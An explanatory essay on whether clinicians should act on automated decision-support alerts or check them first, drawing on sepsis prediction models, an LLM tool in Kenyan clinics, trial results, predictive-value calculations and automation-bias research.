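# Should Clinicians Comply with Automated Decision Support or Reflect on It?

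## Clinical decision support and the two ways of responding to it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians warnings, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* traces computer-based CDS to the 1970s, when the programs were slow to use, connected poorly with other hospital systems and often served only academic purposes. CDS now often works inside the electronic health record, where clinicians read charts, write notes and order drugs and tests. Some CDS gives advice only when a clinician requests it, while the rest shows unrequested messages called alerts. The clinician has to decide whether to act on an alert straight away or check it against the patient first.

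In a typical case, a hospital doctor opens a new patient's chart and sees a banner marking the patient as high risk for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. The doctor has not yet read the history or gone to the bedside. Dr. Patel, who specializes in inpatients, describes this moment in The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a debate in print with a colleague, Dr. Brodkin. Patel used to begin by asking what might be wrong with the patient, but with the banner on the screen, began by asking why the alert had gone off.

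Patel calls the result an "error of deference." On this account, an alert lowers the threshold for acting and makes doing nothing feel like a choice that needs defending, even though doctors don't obey alerts blindly. Patel has seen colleagues start antibiotics because an alert raised the possibility of infection, when the clinical picture did not clearly support it. Others ordered tests because of a risk signal that did not match their bedside findings, or hesitated only because they were uncomfortable overriding the system. Each decision is defensible and breaks no guideline, so nobody records it as a mistake, and overtreatment builds up without any clear error.

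Brodkin replies that doctors without decision support reason through constant interruptions, and even experienced ones fix on a first impression or stop looking once they have a plausible diagnosis. An alert can make a tired doctor reconsider. It also makes care less dependent on who is on shift and leaves a record of when someone could have noticed a problem. Brodkin compares CDS with medical imaging and laboratory tests, which also led to overdiagnosis and false positives until doctors learned to read them.

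Both doctors accept that alerts change how clinicians think. Patel worries about patients who do not have sepsis but get antibiotics anyway, while Brodkin worries about patients who do have it and whose doctors would have missed it without the alert. Any large hospital treats both kinds of patient, but neither doctor estimates how many there are. Patel reports personal observation, and Brodkin argues largely from known weaknesses of human judgment. The piece ends in agreement that decision support should "guide attention, not dictate action," which is hard to dispute but leaves open how thoroughly a doctor should check each alert.

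### Rules, risk scores and language models

How a clinician can check advice depends on what produced it. The simplest CDS applies fixed rules, such as a check for drugs that interact badly. *Shared Interoperable Clinical Decision Support Service for Drug-Allergy Interaction Checks* (Jung, Bae and colleagues, 2022) describes a national service in Korea that compares each new prescription with the patient's recorded allergies. It looks first for the same product or ingredient, then for the same class of ingredient, then for a different substance known to set off the same allergy. By December 2021 the service had run 1,008,357 checks for 67 health care providers and returned 33,504 warnings, about 3.3%. The same prescription and allergy entry always give the same answer, and a doctor who doubts a warning can check whether the patient is really allergic to that drug.

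A clinician can't check a statistical risk score by looking up a single fact. COMPOSER, a model that the University of California San Diego uses in two emergency departments, combines laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medications into one estimate of whether sepsis will begin within the next four hours. To check that estimate, a clinician mostly has to go and see whether the patient looks septic. As Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, the model abstains and marks a case as "indeterminate" when the patient's data look too unlike the cases it learned from.

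The newest kind of advice comes from large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, which can read clinical notes and write free-text recommendations. AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, is the best-documented example. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda had earlier put decision trees for common conditions into its record system. The trees, together with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But they covered only some conditions, and clinicians still had gaps in history taking and diagnosis. An LLM can comment on almost anything in the notes. The version of AI Consult in the study ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

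LLM advice comes with reasons in plain prose, which makes it easier to check than a bare score, though the reasons can be wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 answers from an earlier version of AI Consult, and the physicians found invented or inaccurate content in 50. In one, the model misread "FGC," a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition," as "female genital circumcision." A clinician who reads the answer with the note in mind would catch this error immediately.

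Hospitals can also combine these methods. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a setup in which COMPOSER passes patients with uncertain scores to an LLM, which weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it. Some LLM tools never send alerts. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe an assistant they installed at a European university hospital. It answers physicians' questions inside the record, mostly to summarize charts, find information and draft notes.

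### From the record to the order

*CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health data standards organization HL7, defines one way to deliver an alert. When the clinician takes a triggering action in the record, such as opening a chart, selecting a drug or preparing to sign an order, the record sends the CDS service a request with the patient data it needs. The service should respond in about half a second, because the clinician is waiting. It returns a "card," which can carry information, a link, or a suggestion that the clinician may accept or reject. The record can then report the outcome to the service. Korea's allergy check follows this pattern and runs just before the doctor signs the prescription.

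Another system, AI Consult, runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another. The record sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a color, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, which makes it an interruptive alert. The pop-up still leaves the decision with the clinician, unlike a hard stop, which blocks an order until the clinician changes it or obtains an exception.

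Penda first considered running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change it. So even correct advice can come too late for a clinician to use comfortably.

The alert doesn't always go to the doctor. COMPOSER sends its alert to the nurse, partly because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and might not have the right chart open. Nurses respond by picking from a list, and more than half the time they chose "Will Notify MD Immediately." Some of the checking therefore happens before the physician hears about the alert. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study in which software notifies the hospital's rapid response team directly.

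### What the record shows about the response

Suppose the doctor who saw the sepsis banner orders antibiotics. The doctor has followed the alert, which means acting as the system recommends, whether or not anyone checked the advice first. Compliance means following the alert because of the banner alone. Reflection means weighing the recommendation against independent evidence about the patient, such as the history, examination and laboratory results, before accepting or rejecting it. A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it or acting against it, with or without careful thought.

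Whether a doctor overrides or follows the system is not a reliable sign of whether they used judgment. A doctor who reflects will often agree with the system, and will agree more often the better the system is.

Patel's scene also suggests that reflection takes more than a pause. If a doctor reads the chart to find out why the alert went off, the search is still guided by the alert. The doctor may look mainly for real evidence that explains it, such as a fast pulse or a raised white cell count, and give less attention to the ordinary reasons a patient might have both.

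Decision support feedback records whether clinicians follow a suggestion, but mostly not whether they reflect on it. In HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback definitions*, the feedback entry has one field for the suggestion the clinician accepted and another for the reason for an override. The recorded acceptance is the same whether a doctor examined the patient for ten minutes before agreeing or clicked without looking. An override reason provides a little more information, but a clinician can choose one from a list in a second, so it doesn't show whether they reflected first.

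Usage figures don't show whether doctors reflected on a warning. In a four-month period in 2021, doctors who received a warning from the Korean allergy service changed 9.07% of the prescriptions and left the rest as they were, according to Jung and colleagues. Some who left a prescription unchanged may have known that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, while others may have dismissed the warning without considering it. The logs don't distinguish between these groups, or show how many of the doctors who changed a prescription had checked the allergy.

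Researchers can work around this by planting wrong advice in an experiment and seeing who catches it. They can also use cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. For example, clinicians might be asked to record their own judgment before they see the system's, which shows what they thought without the advice.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Whether a response served the patient depends on whether the advice was right. Crossing that with what the clinician did gives four outcomes, here for the sepsis banner:

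| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance: a septic patient gets early treatment | Wrongly rejected good advice: a septic patient waits |
| Advice is wrong | Commission error: a patient without sepsis gets needless antibiotics | Correct rejection: the doctor looks for the real problem |

A commission error is a mistake that a clinician makes by following wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines it more narrowly, counting only cases where the clinician already has information that contradicts the advice. This excludes clinicians who never looked for such information. The broader definition fits the table better, since the patient gets the same needless drug whether or not the clinician had looked.

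Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it covers the top-left and bottom-right cells. Compliance always falls in the left-hand column. A clinician who complied with every alert would be right as often as the alerts are, a share called the positive predictive value (PPV). Reflection can do better only if the commission errors it prevents outnumber the pieces of good advice it leads clinicians to reject.

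Automation bias and alert fatigue can both lead clinicians to respond wrongly to decision support. Automation bias is the tendency to use a system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which clinicians follow incorrect advice. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention after many irrelevant or wrong alerts, and it leads clinicians to dismiss good advice along with the bad.

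Both kinds of mistake occurred in the Kenyan clinics. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 answers and found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. So more than half of this advice got into the final notes in some form, even though clinicians had to press a button to get it and kept full authority over the decision. The team's follow-up found no patients who came to harm. Across the whole sample, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, but this is limited evidence of wrongly rejected advice because many of the original notes were already fine.

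Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked at rejection more directly in a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. An expert panel rated 1,000 red alerts from AI Consult and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The published totals don't show how the panel rated the rejected alerts. But only 82 alerts were rated below "mostly safe and appropriate," so even if clinicians rejected all of those, at least 150 of the 232 rejections went against advice that the panel considered sound.

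The table has no cell for the 573 partial responses, in which a clinician might, for example, order the test the model suggested but keep the antibiotic it recommended against. Partial responses were the most common kind in the trial, and any study that counts only "followed" and "overrode" has to record each one as one or the other.

### When the system is silent

The table also leaves out patients for whom no alert appeared. An omission error is a problem that a clinician misses because the system did not flag it. In Korea's allergy check, this can happen even when the rule works perfectly. The service needs an allergy code, which the doctor has to look up, but most providers stored allergies as free text when the service began. If nobody enters the code, the service can't check the prescription against the allergy, and the doctor sees no warning, just as for a patient with no allergies.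 *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a simulated prescribing experiment in which participants whose software failed to warn them missed 28.7% more errors than participants with no decision support.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish "compliance," which is responding to an alarm, from "reliance," which is trusting its silence. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) raised the distinction as a possibility, and Meyer developed it into a framework in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. This sense of compliance is broader than the one used so far, since it includes people who check the alarm before responding. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, use "over-compliance" for accepting every suggestion without confirming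 it, which is closer to the earlier sense. They use "over-reliance" for assuming that all is well, and no longer monitoring, because no alarm has sounded.

A hypothetical example shows why an alert and the absence of one deserve different amounts of trust. In a group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. An alert fires for 40 of them and for 160 patients who don't have it. The alert's positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 40 out of 200, or 20%, so a doctor has good reason to doubt any one alert. Of the 800 patients with no alert, 790 don't have sepsis, which gives a negative predictive value of almost 99%, but the other 10 do have it.

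Drnec and colleagues report that false alarms make users slower to act on alarms, because they stop to verify them, while missed problems make users monitor more closely when there is no alarm. When the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) falls below about 0.75, people start to distrust the absence of alarms too and spend too much time monitoring the system. Much of this evidence comes from target-detection tasks, where participants have time to keep watching. A doctor with 20 patients may not have that time, and could end up doubting the alerts while still assuming that no alert means no problem.

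## When acting on an alert is better than checking it first

Whether a doctor should comply with an alert or check it first depends on how many alerts are true, how much the doctor gains by acting on a true one, how much the doctor loses by acting on a false one, and how quick and reliable the check is. A short calculation can combine these factors. Sepsis alerts are a good example to use because several research teams have measured how often they are right.

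### How often an alert is right

An alert's PPV follows from three other numbers. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of those patients for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of all other patients for whom it stays silent. True alerts are the sick patients it catches, and false alerts are the other patients it fails to leave alone, so:

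PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the earlier group of 1,000 patients, 50 had sepsis and the alert fired for 40 of them, so prevalence was 5% and sensitivity was 80%. If specificity is 85%, the alert also fires for 15% of the other 950 patients, or about 142 people. Only 40 of the 182 alerts are then true, a PPV of about 22%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 57% in a unit where 20% of patients have sepsis and 5% in one where only 1% do. A doctor who moves from intensive care to a general ward, where sepsis is less common, should therefore trust the same alert less.

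Real data show the same pattern. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran a sepsis model silently across 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Prevalence was 3.3%, sensitivity 62% and specificity 87.6%, which gives a PPV of 14.5%. PPV also depends on specificity, which was 99.2% in patients under 34 but only 67.8% in those over 69, presumably because older patients have abnormal readings for many other reasons. Alerts were right less often in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%), even though sepsis was ten times as common.

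Acting on an alert without checking it is hardest to justify when the condition is rare. Researchers often grade a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) describes models for children in emergency departments with AUCs above 0.92. But when set to miss few cases, they found only one child who would develop sepsis for every 45 to 68 evaluations they triggered.

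### Ignoring, complying and reflecting

Now suppose a doctor picks one policy for all alerts of a given kind. The following symbols describe the average alert, in arbitrary units of benefit to patients:

- p is the PPV.
- B is the benefit of acting on a true alert.
- C is the harm of acting on a false one.
- k is the cost of checking.
- s is the chance that a check confirms a true alert.
- t is the chance that a check rejects a false one.

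Ignoring every alert changes nothing, so it scores 0. Complying gains B on true alerts and loses C on false ones:

Complying = pB − (1 − p)C

Reflecting keeps only the true alerts that the check confirms, and suffers only the false ones that slip through, but pays for a check every time:

Reflecting = psB − (1 − p)(1 − t)C − k

Subtracting one from the other shows that reflecting beats complying when

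(1 − p)tC > p(1 − s)B + k

The left side is the harm that checking prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when a doctor rejects a true alert after checking it, plus the time and effort the check takes.

Suppose B = 10, C = 2, k = 0.3, s = 0.85 and t = 0.7. These numbers are invented, and only the comparison between policies is meaningful.

| Situation | Ignore | Comply | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
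| PPV of 22% | 0 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| PPV of 60% | 0 | 5.20 | 4.56 |
| PPV of 22%, but the alert sways the check | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Acting on every alert without checking it first is better when the PPV is above about 38%. At a PPV of 60%, for example, the doctor who checks has many more true alerts to reject by mistake than at 22%, and each mistaken rejection harms a patient five times as much as a needless treatment. At 22%, most alerts are false, and checking prevents more harm by weeding them out than it causes through the few true alerts the doctor rejects. Below about 10%, even checking does more harm than good, and patients would be better off if nobody looked at the alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites PPVs from 5.8% to 54% for emergency department sepsis alerts, a range that includes both thresholds.

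The PPV above which complying is better than checking depends on what acting on the alert involves. If it means an extra blood sample, C might be 0.4, which makes tC smaller than k. Checking is then never better than complying, whatever the PPV, because the burden of the check outweighs the harm it prevents. If acting means a treatment with serious side effects and C is 10, checking is better until the PPV reaches about 79%. The same doctor could therefore sensibly draw blood based on a banner alone but go to the bedside before ordering antibiotics.

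In the last row of the table, the alert influences the check, because a doctor with sepsis already in mind tends to find signs of it. The doctor confirms 95% of true alerts but rejects only 30% of false ones. Reflecting scores 0.70 and complying scores 0.64, so the lead for reflecting has shrunk from 0.46 to 0.06. This doctor spends the same time on the check and would honestly report having done it, but still treats 70% of the patients with false alerts. The alert-driven antibiotics that Dr. Patel describes in The Hospitalist may have followed checks like this.

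### Delay, workload and shared mistakes

The model leaves out several things that matter at the bedside, including the risk that a sick patient may get worse while the doctor checks. In the example with a PPV of 22%, reflecting loses its entire advantage over complying if the delay removes about a quarter of the benefit of treatment for patients whose alerts the doctor confirms. A loss that large seems quite possible for a patient already in shock, but a ten-minute check at the bedside probably does very little harm to a patient who might become septic that evening.

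The model also treats each alert in isolation. On a busy shift, checking one alert takes time away from other patients, so k rises with the number of alerts. At a PPV of 22%, reflecting is worse than complying once k exceeds about 0.76. Staff may stop responding to alerts before k gets that high. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

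s and t also depend on the assumption that the doctor has evidence independent of the software's. If developers train software on what doctors did in the past, it may flag the patients doctors already suspect and miss the ones doctors miss. The doctor's agreement then adds little evidence, even though it looks like confirmation. This seems to have happened with the best-known sepsis alert in the United States.

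### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at University of Michigan hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.63. It triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Sepsis was present in 843 of the hospitalizations with alerts, a PPV of 12%.

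Even this overstates how useful the alerts were. Only 183 flagged patients, about one for every 38 alerts, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. For the other true alerts, doctors were already treating the patient in time, so acting on the alert would have added little. When B is close to zero for most true alerts, the case for complying is much weaker than it looks from the PPV.

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains why its result was lower in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize and when. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a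 later study at the same university, which found that the model did no better than chance when limited to data from before patients received any tests or treatment for sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, setting the alert threshold at each to catch 60% of cases. The table below also includes the 2021 results and those from Tufts, where the researchers used an untuned copy. Its last two columns show the results of putting each PPV into the model above, with the same invented values for everything else.

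| Site and version | Prevalence | Specificity | PPV | Comply | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 7% | 83% | 12% | −0.56 | 0.19 |
| Michigan, version 2 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | −0.44 | 0.28 |
| Tufts, version 2 | 3.3% | 88% | 14.5% | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland), version 2 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Emory (Atlanta), version 2 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.38 |
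| Oregon Health & Science, version 2 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 1.12 | 1.47 |

Reflecting gives better results than obeying at every system, and at Michigan and Tufts a doctor who obeyed every alert would do worse than one who had never seen any. Only a fairly large change in B and C would alter this. With C at 2, obeying every alert at Michigan would help only if B were above about 13. The table also shows that a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a single alert is right. MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four systems (0.92, against 0.85 in Oregon), but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients had sepsis.

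The second version is better than the first. Its PPV at the four systems was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. It also relies much less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order. That leaves plenty of time to check the alert, which weakens the argument for acting immediately to avoid delay.

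These figures call for some caution. The study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. Clinicians could see the alerts, so an alert could have been counted as correct because it prompted those orders. According to the study, this effect was probably small, since sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived. Many hospitals also haven't switched to that version. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organizations still ran version 1. Epic also told TechTarget that a 2026 meta-analysis of its prediction tools drew largely on first-generation models.

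All of these PPVs count each hospital stay once, however often the alert fires, so they overstate how often the individual alerts a doctor sees are right. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues checked at each hour whether sepsis followed a high score within the next eight hours, the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. In the illustrative model, that is too low for even checking an alert to be worthwhile, although a doctor who has just examined a patient can deal with a repeat alert quickly. Muting repeats for eight hours reduces the number of alerts, but at Tufts it also lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts on patients who later became septic suppressed the correct alerts that would have followed.

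### TREWS and the alerts that clinicians confirmed

The most cited evidence for acting quickly comes from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed to detect sepsis. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reports that US regulators have cleared it. In papers from 2022, its developers described how it worked at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, covers the mortality study, which monitored 590,736 patients and analyzed 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients died less often if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than if no clinician did. Scientific American put the reduction in deaths at nearly 20 percent and attributed it to the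 system.

The comparison can't show that, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or a slow response. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias partly for this reason. A clinician who confirms an alert promptly may work on a better-staffed unit or be more attentive, and either would help the patient with or without TREWS. The patients probably differ as well. Doctors can confirm a textbook case of sepsis in minutes, while a patient with heart failure, kidney disease and a slight fever may puzzle them for hours and be more likely to die whatever they do.

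The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but they could only adjust for what the record contained. Research on SEP-1, a set of sepsis treatment steps that US hospitals must report on, shows how much differences between patients can matter. According to CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, patients whose care fell short of SEP-1 tended to be older, with more other illnesses and a more complex presentation. Once the SEP-1 researchers adjusted for these differences, following the steps was no longer associated with better survival. This doesn't prove that the TREWS result would disappear too, but differences between patients could skew both comparisons.

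Using TREWS to argue for compliance has a further problem. Confirming an alert means agreeing that it is right, and many of the clinicians who confirmed one had presumably looked at the patient first, so the study may well be comparing fast reflection with slow reflection. It also included only patients who had sepsis, which leaves out those who got antibiotics they didn't need. If p is 1 in the model above, complying scores 10 and reflecting 8.2, and complying would score higher whatever the other values were, because there are no false alerts for a check to catch.

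### Trials that assigned alerts at random

Randomized trials avoid the problem of who responds quickly by comparing patients whose clinicians could see an alert with patients whose clinicians couldn't. Such trials used to be scarce. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) found 22 studies of emergency department alerts, one of which was randomized.

SCREEN is by far the largest trial since then. Arabi and colleagues published it in 2025, and Critical Care Reviews appraises it in detail. Groups of wards in five Saudi hospitals switched on an alert one after another, in random order. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital with the alert visible and 3.1% with it hidden. After the researchers adjusted for the ward and the time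 period, the alert was associated with a 15% lower risk of death.

Whether SCREEN shows a benefit depends on that adjustment. The wards switched over during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group, so a raw comparison probably makes the alert look worse than it is. But an effect that appears only after adjustment is less certain than one visible in the raw numbers. The trial also measured harm. Patients in the alert group had 30% higher adjusted odds of a new *C. difficile" infection, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher adjusted odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment. But they picked up fewer drug-resistant bacteria, which overtreatment alone wouldn't explain.

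Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, tested machine-learning alerts in four pediatric emergency departments and found no effect. Among the 1,331 visits in which clinicians suspected sepsis, 39.0% of children with the alert and 38.9% without it received antibiotics and fluids within an hour. The estimate for septic shock was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Clinicians found the alerts valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using them six months later.

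In other trials, alerts did speed up treatment. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The same review describes a US trial with 598 patients in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks, with a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5 in the other group.

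Faster or more complete treatment has not reliably meant fewer deaths, though. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, paging clinicians raised the share of patients who received the full recommended care from 17.1% to 22.7%, but mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without. Cultures found no microbe in about 69% of these patients. Some of them will still have had sepsis, but the figure suggests that much of the extra treatment went to people without a bacterial infection. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested feedback instead of alerts, with an LLM reviewing how 66 emergency physicians had treated sepsis. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance with SEP-1 was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without, and that deaths did not change significantly. The trial had only 301 patients,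 so it could have missed a real effect on deaths.

Studies without randomization tend to show better results. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared the months before and after one health system made Epic's model visible to clinicians. Inpatient mortality was 1.21%, compared with a statistical forecast of 1.82% without the model, and antibiotic use was also lower than forecast. Something else probably contributed to the one-third drop in deaths. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, according to federal figures cited by the University of Michigan, so the alert on its own would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Other changes can easily affect such comparisons. In *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025), which covers 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service, mortality fell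 at all three hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening, but the fall was significant at only two after adjustment for existing trends.

None of these trials told some clinicians to comply and others to reflect. They tested the alert together with whatever mix of responses it got, so a trial that found no benefit could mean that clinicians ignored good alerts, obeyed bad ones, or had already spotted the patients who mattered. A study by Gallo and colleagues comes closer to testing a particular response. Its alert, for patients at risk of deterioration in general, called a nurse and a physician together for a short discussion. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (2026), the researchers compared patients whose risk scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should otherwise be nearly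 identical. The alert and discussion lowered the share of patients who needed an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, but the alert that helped them led to a quick check by two people, with no treatment ordered automatically.

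## How clinicians come to follow wrong advice

In the calculation above, checking an alert lost most of its advantage once the alert influenced the check. A doctor can spend ten minutes examining a patient and still accept the software's wrong answer. Automation bias includes this error as well as accepting the answer without checking. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and have since proposed several causes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cautions that it is still unclear which of these causes are real, and under what conditions. But experiments have found people making errors at every stage of a decision, from forming a first idea about the patient to learning the outcome.

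### From the first suggestion to the wrong decision

Advice that arrives early gives the doctor a starting hypothesis. People tend to stay close to the first piece of information they get, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts, who looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumor cells. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers modeled each final estimate as a weighted average:

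Final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

If w is the weight an expert gives the AI's estimate, an expert with a w of 0 ignores the AI, and one with a w of 1 adopts its answer. The researchers fitted weights of 0.55 for the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. So an expert who would have estimated 20% tumor cells alone, and then sees 40% from the AI, ends up at about 29%. That moves the estimate above the 25% minimum for direct DNA sequencing. If the sample actually has too few tumor cells, the test may miss a mutation and point to the wrong treatment.

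Moving about halfway toward a second opinion is sensible if that opinion is independent and as good as one's own. But the experts also moved toward the AI's estimates when those were poor, though not as far. When they had only ten seconds per image, the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

When clinicians see the advice also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when a written explanation came first.

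Doctors search less once they have a hypothesis. Human-factors studies cited in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that people who looked up less of the information that could verify a system's advice made more commission errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when an AI marked bowel growths for them. Every search has to stop somewhere, and doctors usually stop once the findings fit an explanation, so searching less need not be a sign of laziness. A sepsis banner supplies an explanation at the start, so the search may end before the doctor reaches the medication list.

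Suppose the doctor does check the medication list and sees that a patient with a raised white cell count takes steroids, which can raise the count without any infection. This should count against sepsis. But steroids also weaken the immune system, so a doctor who already has sepsis in mind may read the same entry as another reason to suspect it. In some experiments, participants opened all the information they needed to see that the system was wrong and still followed its advice. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing." A hospital therefore can't confirm that a doctor reflected on the advice just by logging which parts of the chart the doctor opened.

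### Learning the wrong lesson from the outcome

A doctor might still discover that the advice was wrong by seeing how patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people from an online survey platform who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

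In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was 0.

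The reason becomes clearer from what the average doctor in the second experiment would have seen. These counts follow from the treatment and recovery rates, rounded to whole patients:

| AI's label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Low sensitivity | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

The doctor saw the drug apparently succeed 16 times in one group and 8 times in the other because the doctor treated twice as many patients in the first group. The extra successes can make the drug look twice as effective there. In the "low sensitivity" group, doctors who gave more doses also rated the drug as more effective, which fits this explanation.

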